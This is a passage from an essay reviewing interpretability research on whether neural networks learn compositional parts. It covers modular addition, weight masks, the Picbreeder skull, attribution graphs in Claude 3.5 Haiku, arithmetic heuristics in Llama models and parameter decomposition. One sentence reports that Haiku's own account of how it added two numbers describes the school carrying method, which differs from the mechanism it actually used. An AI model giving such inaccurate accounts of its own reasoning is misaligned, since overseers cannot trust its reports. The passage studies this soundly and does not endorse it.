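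Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between fully fixed and fully adjustable. Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock quite sharply as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had the clean circles that both algorithms require. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These percentages do not measure how common circles are in ordinary transformers, because the experiment deliberately included many with weakened attention and used a strict test for a clean circle. Still, the results show that a famous, fully explained network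 can be unusual even among small networks trained on the same task.

### Looking for modules with weight masks

Working out an algorithm by hand is slow and works best when the algorithm is tidy. Another approach starts from a known subtask and searches for the weights that carry it out. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights and then learned a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. The mask had to preserve performance on one subtask while keeping as few weights as possible.

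Csordás and colleagues used the masks to check whether networks specialise, using different weights for different subtasks, and whether they reuse their parts, using the same weights wherever a subtask recurs. In one experiment, a network received two separate pairs of numbers and had to add up each pair. The masks for the two additions had little in common, so the network had apparently learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing one routine. Across several architectures and tasks, the networks showed a fair amount of specialisation but very little reuse.

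Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick found more evidence that networks decompose in *Break It Down* (2023). Each of their tasks combined two subroutines. One task was to pick the odd one out of several images, which required a network to detect both whether one shape lay inside another and whether shapes touched. They learned a mask that selected weights for one subroutine, then removed those weights and tested the remaining network. In many cases the network lost that subroutine and largely kept the other, as one would expect if each had its own subnetwork. They saw this in image and language models, though not in every one, and pretraining without labels seemed to make it more consistent.

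The two findings are compatible, because a network can keep different operations separate and still build a new copy of the same operation each time it needs one. For premise 3, this would mean that some of the parts exist, but that the network has far more of them than the task's function graph does. A researcher who understood one copy could not infer from it how the others work, or even that they exist.

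Searching for a mask can create the subnetwork it is meant to find. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large image network with random, untrained weights contains a subnetwork that classifies photographs about as well as a smaller trained network. The random network had not learned to do this, so finding a mask that performs a subtask is weak evidence that the original network used those weights for it. The removal test by Lepori and colleagues is more convincing because it measures what the network can no longer do once the subnetwork is removed.

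### Skills that build on other skills

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, as in the work on staircases, gradient descent found parts when each part alone gave some information about the answer. The same pattern appears with separate skills in a task based on parity. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave networks 64 random bits and four control bits that specify the question. Each control bit stands for a fixed set of four random bits. The answer is the parity of those four bits if one control bit is on, and the parity of all sixteen if all four are on.

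Like other large parities, the long question is extremely hard to learn directly. When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on it alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When they mixed in the four short questions, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples. The natural explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four short parities and the second combines them, which reduces the long question to a parity of four values.

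The results support this explanation only in part. Networks with one hidden layer, which have no second layer to combine earlier results, learned much more slowly, but 19 out of 40 still succeeded. Some of the benefit of the short questions must therefore come from something other than building on earlier results. For example, the network might learn from them which bits matter. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and do not claim that the effects are as strong in ordinary data.

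To find where the skills were located, Michaud and colleagues then trained networks on two families of questions, each with three short questions and one long question that combined them. The families used different bits, so two separate networks could have handled them, but the trained networks were densely connected, with no visible division. The researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with those that mattered least for the first family's long question, and then briefly retrained the network on that question. After removing as many neurons as they could without losing the network's ability to answer it, they could often still recover some ability on the other family's long question. The two skills evidently shared neurons, although nothing in the task linked them.

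The degree of overlap depended heavily on the random starting weights. In some runs, the skills were separate enough that removing neurons could eliminate one skill and keep the other. Networks with the same task, architecture and training procedure can therefore differ in how cleanly their skills separate, and this difference can't be inferred from their accuracy.

Removing whole neurons is a demanding test of whether skills are separate, because skills that occupy overlapping directions, as superposition implies, could be distinct and still share every neuron. Michaud and colleagues also made the network sparse by training it further on the first family's long question with a penalty on the number of neurons in use, after which the other skill did not come back. But this training did not reward keeping the other skill, so the result shows that further training could produce a separate solution,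 not that the original network contained one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The most striking evidence against premise 3 comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compared two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. The site showed a visitor fifteen pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next generation by varying their networks, occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no target and chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to the skull.

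Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using stochastic gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. Its picture looks identical to the original.

Such networks are unusually easy to inspect. Their only inputs are the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, so one can draw any neuron's activation over all possible inputs as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the hidden layers contain many irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

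Changing one weight at a time also affected the two networks' pictures differently. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the trained network, every weight tested distorted the picture in a way that made no sense.

They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape shared by the two sides of the face, separately in several places. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The evolved network comes close to the opposite ideal, a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and separately from the rest. The evolved weights show that a solution with readable parts exists for this architecture, so premise 2 holds for the skull. Gradient descent did not find such a solution,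 so premise 3 fails.

The separate additions that Csordás and colleagues found are a milder case of fracture, and the overlapping parity skills are a case of entanglement. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which takes up the hypothesis, describes the difference in terms of observing and intervening, since two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently when somebody changes something inside them.

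### Is the comparison fair?

The trained network could have clean features along directions that cut across the neurons, but Kumar and colleagues think this unlikely because its patterns contain so much fine, irregular detail. They also redrew the activations along their main directions of variation, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved one still produced meaningful variations. These results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, but a researcher could still find clean features with a cleverer choice of directions.

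The evolved network also had an advantage that came from people's choices more than from evolution itself. People had selected its ancestors over many generations, and they probably preferred pictures whose offspring were also good, since visitors soon lose interest in a network when most of its mutations produce nonsense. Joost Huizinga and colleagues found in 2018 that Picbreeder networks often allow separate control of the features people would want to vary, such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem. It is therefore not very surprising that changing a single weight has an effect that makes sense to a human observer.

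Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the disorder to gradient descent itself. They cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley (Stanley also co-wrote the 2025 paper), in which NEAT evolved networks towards fixed Picbreeder images without human guidance. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which hints at the same disorder, so the cause may be the fixed target. In the evolved skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a face, and later changes built on it. A network optimised directly for the finished picture can reproduce the left and right sides correctly without encoding the symmetry between them.

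### From one picture to a large model

Kumar and colleagues use the skull picture to reason about large language models. The picture shows the network's response to every possible input, so they compare it to everything a large model can do, not to a single answer. If the comparison holds, a model could give excellent answers on every subject and still be as disorganised inside as the network that produces the skull.

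The skull network shows that a network can produce the right output with a patchwork instead of structured parts. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is in a language model, because the training conditions differ in the respect that matters for compositional sparsity. The argument that networks must exploit structure starts from the curse of dimensionality, and the skull network has only two independent inputs, since the distance from the centre follows from the other two. It is also trained on every pixel, so it never has to generalise and can reproduce the image perfectly without using the skull's symmetry. If networks form parts only when they need them to generalise, this is where we would least expect to find them. A language model is trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible texts and has to handle new ones. The addition network also had to generalise, because it was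 trained on only 30% of the pairs, and it went from memorising to a structured method.

Kumar and colleagues consider a version of this reply. If a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, it might at some point become more efficient to represent symmetry once, and the fractured pieces might merge, perhaps through something like grokking. They leave the experiment to others and point out that more examples might instead produce more fracture with a lower error. Their main answer is that new scientific ideas and other frontiers of knowledge will always have few examples, so fracture should persist where original thinking matters most. That is a reasonable worry about creativity, but it is less of a problem for interpretability, which could still succeed on the large part of a model's behavior that is well covered by its training data.

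Kumar and colleagues also take some failures of large models as signs that a model uses different mechanisms for what should be one skill. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence.

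These are a few trials on models that are now long outdated, and the results have other possible explanations. For example, changing single words in a sentence tends to produce bad grammar, which a language model has learned to avoid, while lists of numbers don't have this problem. Kumar and colleagues count a failure as evidence of fracture, but when a later model succeeds, they reply that the fracture may still be there, hidden like the one in the skull. On their view, only an examination of a network's internals could show that it is free of fracture.

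One such example is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contain the state of the board, which nobody had given it. Kumar and colleagues report that later work found the network updates this state using many narrow rules. One rule applies only when somebody has just played on the square A4 and the two squares next to it are occupied. A human player would use one rule for captures anywhere on the board. The network has parts that a person can read, but far more of them than the game requires, so the example supports fracture much better than entanglement.

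### Depth, wiring and a compositional score

If fixed targets usually lead to fractured networks, a different architecture might help. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, using the Picbreeder skull, a butterfly and an apple. They first kept the evolved network's wiring, gave its weights new random values and trained it by gradient descent. Some symmetrical, readable features appeared, but only with suitable training settings, which suggests that the wiring helps but is not enough on its own.

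They then looked for suitable wiring without evolution, using a method called similarity-based pruning. It starts with a trained network and compares the activation patterns of the neurons in each layer. When two patterns are similar, it deletes one of the two neurons at random, retrains the rest and repeats. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed much clearer shapes and symmetries. Two neurons count as similar if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for matching patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, exceeds one divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. With twenty active neurons, the threshold is only 0.05, so even nearly unrelated patterns can count as similar.

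Do and colleagues compare networks using a compositional score. They add a fixed amount to one non-zero weight, draw the new picture and show it to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. Three standard pruning methods, which cut networks to the same size, scored 0 on all three pictures. Similarity-based pruning scored between 0.05 and 0.28, and scores were higher for optimisers that also reached a lower training error. None of the optimisers recovered the evolved solution.

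It is not entirely clear what the score measures. According to the paper's main text, a weight passes if the changed picture still shows the same object. Under the judge's instructions, printed in an appendix, it passes if the picture shows a meaningful change, such as a part appearing or disappearing. A weight with no visible effect would pass the first test and fail the second. Changing a weight by a fixed amount also disturbs a network more if its weights are small. And the judge, a version of Qwen3-VL with four billion parameters, may be wrong about odd-looking skulls. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect but say that its rankings match what they see in the neurons. The contrast between 0 and 0.28 is probably real, since the pictures of the neurons also differ, but I would not read much into the exact values.

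The readable features depended heavily on the network's depth. For the skull, the best network had twelve layers, and the features disappeared with eleven or thirteen. The best depth differed from picture to picture. Do and colleagues estimate it from how well the picture compresses as a PNG file, since a more complicated picture should need more steps. The estimate can be wrong by about six layers, so they still have to search for the best depth.

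They also offer a theoretical explanation, that the share of good solutions that are compositional shrinks rapidly as a network becomes wider or deeper than necessary. At the ideal size, they say, this share should approach 1, so training would almost always find a compositional solution. But their proof gives only an upper limit on the share, and their estimates for the ideal size are about 5% for a task with two parts and far less than one in a trillion for a task with ten. An experiment with simple stripe patterns does fit the claim about width. Networks with six neurons per layer, just enough for the task, were the most likely to give each pattern its own neurons, and the likelihood fell as the layers became wider. If this holds more generally, it weakens premise 3, because engineers make large models much wider than any one task requires.

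Finally, Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. This is a small version of the experiment that Kumar and colleagues proposed. Even with similarity-based pruning, no readable parts emerged. But the three pictures have little in common beyond a rough left–right symmetry, and the network was again trained on every pixel of each. A better test would use thousands of skulls and withhold half of some of them, so that the network could draw the missing halves only by using the symmetry.

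## What has been found in language models

Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that next-token prediction leads a network to form compositionally sparse intermediate representations, because it encourages building complicated outputs from simple pieces. To check this version of premise 3, researchers have to look inside models trained on ordinary text. That is harder than studying a network that does modular addition, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a text could continue.

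### How an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as a model predicted the next token for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build one, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Because most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features,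 with an average of 235 active per token.

The imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of a smaller, 18-layer model, the result chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, and tokens it got wrong.)

To study one prompt, they correct the imitation by adding an error term at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also hold attention fixed at its values in the original model. The corrected version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. It is also easy to trace, because each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection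 of strength 0.3 to a later feature contributes 0.6 to it.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of behaviour by a fifth. They then group features that play the same role, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and label the groups by hand.

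A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. With 300 nodes and 30,000 arrows, the average node would have a hundred inputs, far more than an arity of two or three. The published diagrams have only a few boxes because they group nodes together. The small number of active features also isn't good evidence that the model itself computes sparsely, because the transcoder's training penalised active features.

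### From Dallas to Austin

The Dallas experiment that Danhofer and colleagues cite comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have reached "Austin" by first working out that the state was Texas, or it might have memorised the connection between the two cities.

The graph contains two routes to "Austin". In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". In the second, the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly.

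The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote capitals mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

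The researchers also found the features that represent California when the prompt mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, though for some of them the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

The swap is good evidence for a real intermediate step, because replacing only the state changed the answer to the new state's capital. It is weaker evidence about the constituent function that turns a state into its capital. One shared mechanism might handle all fifty states, or the model might have a separate association for each, and a graph for a single prompt cannot distinguish the two. The direct route also complicates premise 3. A model can compute an answer from parts and recall it from memory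 at the same time, and Lindsey and colleagues found several routes operating in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in the successful cases, they say, it captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their most consistent finding is that those mechanisms are very complex, even for simple prompts. The published examples therefore prove that readable steps exist in Haiku, but we cannot infer from them what share of its computation is readable.

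Some of the model's computation remains in the error terms. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect imitation, and the figure for the 18-layer model was 11.5%. Errors enter at every layer, so their effect on a graph can be larger than these averages suggest. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. The problem is worse with unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

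The graphs also do not show how attention selects the words it draws on. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not how the model picked out that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph starts from a feature that marks the correct option and does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Poggio and Fraser's conjecture about language also does not cover how a model selects the few relevant words.

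Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the substitute works in the same way as the original by changing activations in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error but can divide the model too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature that promoted the word was active in only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A function graph made of such features could have many more nodes than the model's own computation requires.

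Sparse autoencoders also have trouble with compounds whose meaning isn't just the sum of their parts, because they rebuild activations by adding up dictionary directions. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary sparse autoencoder must either give the company its own direction, which hides its connection to its parts, or represent it by the two parts, which would look the same as a text that mentions a star and some coffee. *PolySAE* keeps the sum but adds terms for products of two or three features, so a pair of active features can contribute something that neither contributes alone. All these products share a small set of directions to keep the number of parameters manageable.

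In tests on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-2B, this improved the features' average score at classifying text by about 8%. The strength of the learned interactions barely correlated (0.06) with how often features occurred together, which suggests that they capture more than word statistics. But the reconstruction error stayed about the same, so the products seem to organise what the autoencoder already captured without recovering much of what it missed. The missing part can be large, as in the GPT-4 test that Sharkey and colleagues describe.

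### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic allows a more complete test, because researchers can run a model on every problem within some range and see when each part is active. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this for Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Their prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough that each was a single token.

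To find the parts of language models that matter for arithmetic, researchers replaced activations with those from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough for the model to keep answering correctly.

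Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when both numbers are the same, or when the result has a particular remainder or pattern of digits. The model answers 158 to the problem above because many rules each promote that number slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

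The researchers automatically matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The labels are approximate, since a match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those the rule covered. They also chose the types of rule themselves. But removing neurons supports their account. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems.

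On average, more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. In the problems it got wrong, however, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia at several points in training. Its rules accumulated gradually, and they were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest point when it was good at arithmetic. The researchers found no sign of a switch between methods like the one from memorising to trigonometry in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

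### From separate rules to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues later found similar rules in Haiku and also saw how they connect. For 36 + 59, one route estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The only number that ends in 5 and lies within five of 92 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

The second route depends on features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why this intermediate step is necessary. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a feature takes two numbers directly as input and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so those two totals must also add up to more than zero, and at least one of the two problems must activate the feature.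 A single step therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" without also activating for some other sums. The model first has to detect particular pairs of numbers so that a later feature can combine the pairs with the same sum, which means the network's design itself favours small parts arranged in layers.

Interventions mostly confirmed this account. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed Haiku's answer to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column while keeping its estimate of the sum's size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

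When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. So a model's written explanation can follow a different function graph from the one that produced its answer.

The most encouraging result for premise 3 is that Haiku reuses these parts. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in academic references and in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation will end. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to calculate the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is much more reuse than Csordás and colleagues found in their small networks.

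Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested for reuse more systematically in three Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They gave the models the same problems written as bare symbols, Python code and stories. The format made a large difference to accuracy. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in stories. Even so, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons in each late layer preserved nearly all the performance, while removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed it.

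Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from the use of different circuits. This test may not be decisive, because the successful run had already worked out the answer and copying the activations may simply have transferred it. Also, only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same type of rule in all three formats, so many of the reusable parts do somewhat different work in different settings.

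### Do many small rules support the hypothesis?

A collection of narrow rules could count for or against compositional sparsity, depending on the version of the hypothesis. The formal definition concerns how the number of parts grows with the length of the numbers. Rules about the last digit work for numbers of any length. But if each neuron covers a range of 30 results, it takes about 33 neurons to cover the results up to 1,000 and about 33,000 to cover those up to a million, so the number of range rules would grow exponentially with the number of digits. The school method needs only one table of 200 rows, for two digits and a possible carry, and uses it once per digit. It is hard to say how the number of rules in Llama 3 would grow, because the model splits longer numbers into several tokens and then has to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read numbers digit by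 digit might work differently.

The heuristics seem to fit Furman's version less well, because it requires a simple program. A complete table of sums below 1,000 for pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have 500,500 rows. The 3,200 neurons for addition have thousands of weights each, or well over three million in total, so as a description of addition alone they are longer than the table. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's complexity, because the weights need little precision and the same neurons may also serve other purposes. Still, it suggests that the method is less simple than the small number of neurons makes it appear.

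On the other hand, Haiku adds two-digit numbers with a short algorithm, though not the one schools teach. It estimates the sum, finds its last digit, and chooses the number that fits both. Whether a researcher reports a bag of rules or an algorithm may therefore depend on how closely they look and whether they can see how the rules connect. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point by calling what they found a "Graph of Heuristics".

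Other researchers have found more orderly structure. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified separate circuits for different digit positions and confirmed their roles with interventions. This is closer to the low-arity function graph one would draw for addition. In the same year, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues consider this largely compatible with their own results, but some important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit a wave description. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether models use heuristics or a structured algorithm.

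The evidence from arithmetic supports a limited form of premise 3. Training on text produces small parts, some of which the model uses in many settings, but it produces far more parts than the task needs, and they overlap. Nothing in these results suggests that gradient descent tends toward the smallest function graph. The network that learned Othello similarly has many narrow rules for updating the board.

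### Interactions between words in the input

Researchers can also measure how a model's output depends on its input without looking inside the model. Suppose a model rates the review "not bad" at +1. The rating is −2 with "not" hidden, −1 with "bad" hidden, and 0 with both hidden. If the words contributed independently, the full review would score −3. The actual score is 4 higher, and this difference is the interaction between the two words.

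For a text of n words, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which words to hide, and one can write the model's output exactly as a sum with one term for each subset of words. Checking even the small subsets soon takes too much computation, because a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid this search by assuming that only a few terms are large. They choose in advance which words to hide in each run of the model, so that every output combines many interactions. They then separate the interactions with methods from error-correcting codes, which can locate a few wrong bits in a long message without testing each bit. Roughly, the method sorts the possible interactions into groups. If a group contains only one large interaction, the pattern of outputs identifies it, and subtracting it makes the others easier to find. The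 method works for inputs with more than 1,000 parts. On three datasets, covering text sentiment and questions about longer passages, the resulting formula matched the model's outputs better than other explanation methods did.

Butler and colleagues then observed that interactions are often hierarchical, meaning that when several words matter in combination, smaller sets of those words usually matter too. *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses this hierarchy by fitting a series of small decision trees to the model's outputs for texts with some words hidden, then extracting the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many runs of the model as *SPEX* and reproduces the outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each word separately.

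The hierarchical pattern fits the results on staircases, where gradient descent learns a combination more easily if smaller parts of it also affect the answer. But language itself may have this pattern, in which case any good model would show it, however it learned. The method's success is also direct evidence that a model's output often depends on relatively few interactions, because Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when interactions are not sparse. A comparison with other methods shows only which approximation is best, though, and even the best may leave much of the output unexplained.

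Having few interactions is also different from compositional sparsity. Parity is a single term in this kind of sum, even if it involves every word. AND has a small Boolean circuit but needs a term for every subset of its inputs. With many inputs, a sparse formula for AND would be close to a constant and would miss the one input for which AND is true. A model could therefore compute its answer in small steps and still be a poor fit for *SPEX*.

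The measurements also apply to one text at a time. They describe how the model responds when parts of that text are hidden, and it may respond to such fragments in ways it never would to normal writing. To check whether the interactions are meaningful, Kang and colleagues compared them with the supporting facts that people had marked in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one document. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations are a flat set of words, so they can confirm which words matter but not how the words combine. Because the method uses only inputs and outputs, its findings support the claim that the learned function has simple structure near particular texts, but they are not evidence for or against premise 3.

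### Which models this evidence covers

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as a lightweight model. The Llama models in the arithmetic experiments are from the same year, and GPT-J and GPT-2 are older. All of them are far behind the strongest models of 2026. A much more capable model may not have the same parts, or they may not be as easy to find. The tools for finding them have become easier to use, however. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public library for finding circuits made of features, which people can also use through the website Neuronpedia.

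More capable models may reuse their parts more and still be harder to decompose with the same tools. Lindsey and colleagues measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, which suggests that more capable models share more of their parts across languages. But transcoder error was almost twice as large for Haiku as for the 18-layer model, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

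## Methods that look for parts and networks trained to have them

A transcoder divides a model's activations into features and has to imitate the layers between them. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Other researchers train networks, such as sparse ones, whose parts are easy to find. If parameter decomposition works on an ordinary dense network, in which nearly every weight is non-zero, then such networks probably contain small parts already. Training a sparse network can show only that a network with small parts can do the task.

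### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. They write all of a network's weights as one long list θ and look for components, which are lists of the same length that add up to it:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component should contain one mechanism, even if that mechanism involves neurons in several layers. For example, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue. Deleting it should change only the model's answers about the colour of the sky.

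Gradient descent finds the components by minimising three penalties. The faithfulness penalty is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.

The minimality penalty favours using few components on each input. The method estimates from gradients how strongly each component affects the output. It then adds up only the components with the strongest effects, runs the network with those weights and penalises any difference from the original output. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also penalised differences in the hidden activations, because a different computation could otherwise produce the same output.

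The simplicity penalty is meant to lower the rank of each component's weight matrices. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it, where each piece computes a single weighted sum of the incoming activations and outputs the result along a single direction. Because gradient descent cannot minimise a whole number directly, the penalty instead adds up the strengths of the pieces (the singular values), each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, the penalty is 2 for one piece of strength 4 and about 2.8 for two pieces of strength 2, so training favours fewer pieces.

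All three penalties are necessary. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as one component. Without faithfulness, the method could invent a new component for every input, and without minimality, it could split the weights arbitrarily.

The objective assumes that a network has separate mechanisms and uses only a few of them at a time. This assumption is related to compositional sparsity but not the same. Components are closer to constituent functions than dictionary directions are, and Braun and colleagues describe them as steps in the network's algorithm. But a rank-one component can depend on a weighted sum of every neuron in a layer. The objective therefore counts a component as simple if it has low rank, even though it may have thousands of inputs.

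### Toy networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues tested the method on tiny networks whose mechanisms they knew. One of these stores forty features in ten neurons by superposition. Each feature has its own ten weights, so a correct decomposition has forty components, one for each feature. The method found them almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the true weights, although the components were about 6% too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not have found all forty, since a matrix with ten rows gives at most ten pieces.

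A second network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of a hundred inputs. It has only fifty neurons, so each neuron helps with several functions. The method started with 130 components, some of which dropped out during training, and found one for each function that relied on the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues then deleted half of the components at a time. The output barely changed if the components for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply if they were deleted. Some components also contained part of a second function, more often in a version of the network with the fifty neurons spread over two layers.

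The experiments show that the method can recover known parts, but it needs too much memory and computation for larger networks. Each component is as long as the full list of weights, and the number of components may grow with the size of the network, so in the worst case the memory needed grows with the square of the number of weights. For 28 million weights, that would mean storing about 780 trillion numbers. The method also often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer. Braun and colleagues considered this version suitable only for toy models.

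### Removing parts at random and on purpose

Later in 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, a version that needs fewer computing resources. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for a full copy of the matrix. Researchers can later group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components.

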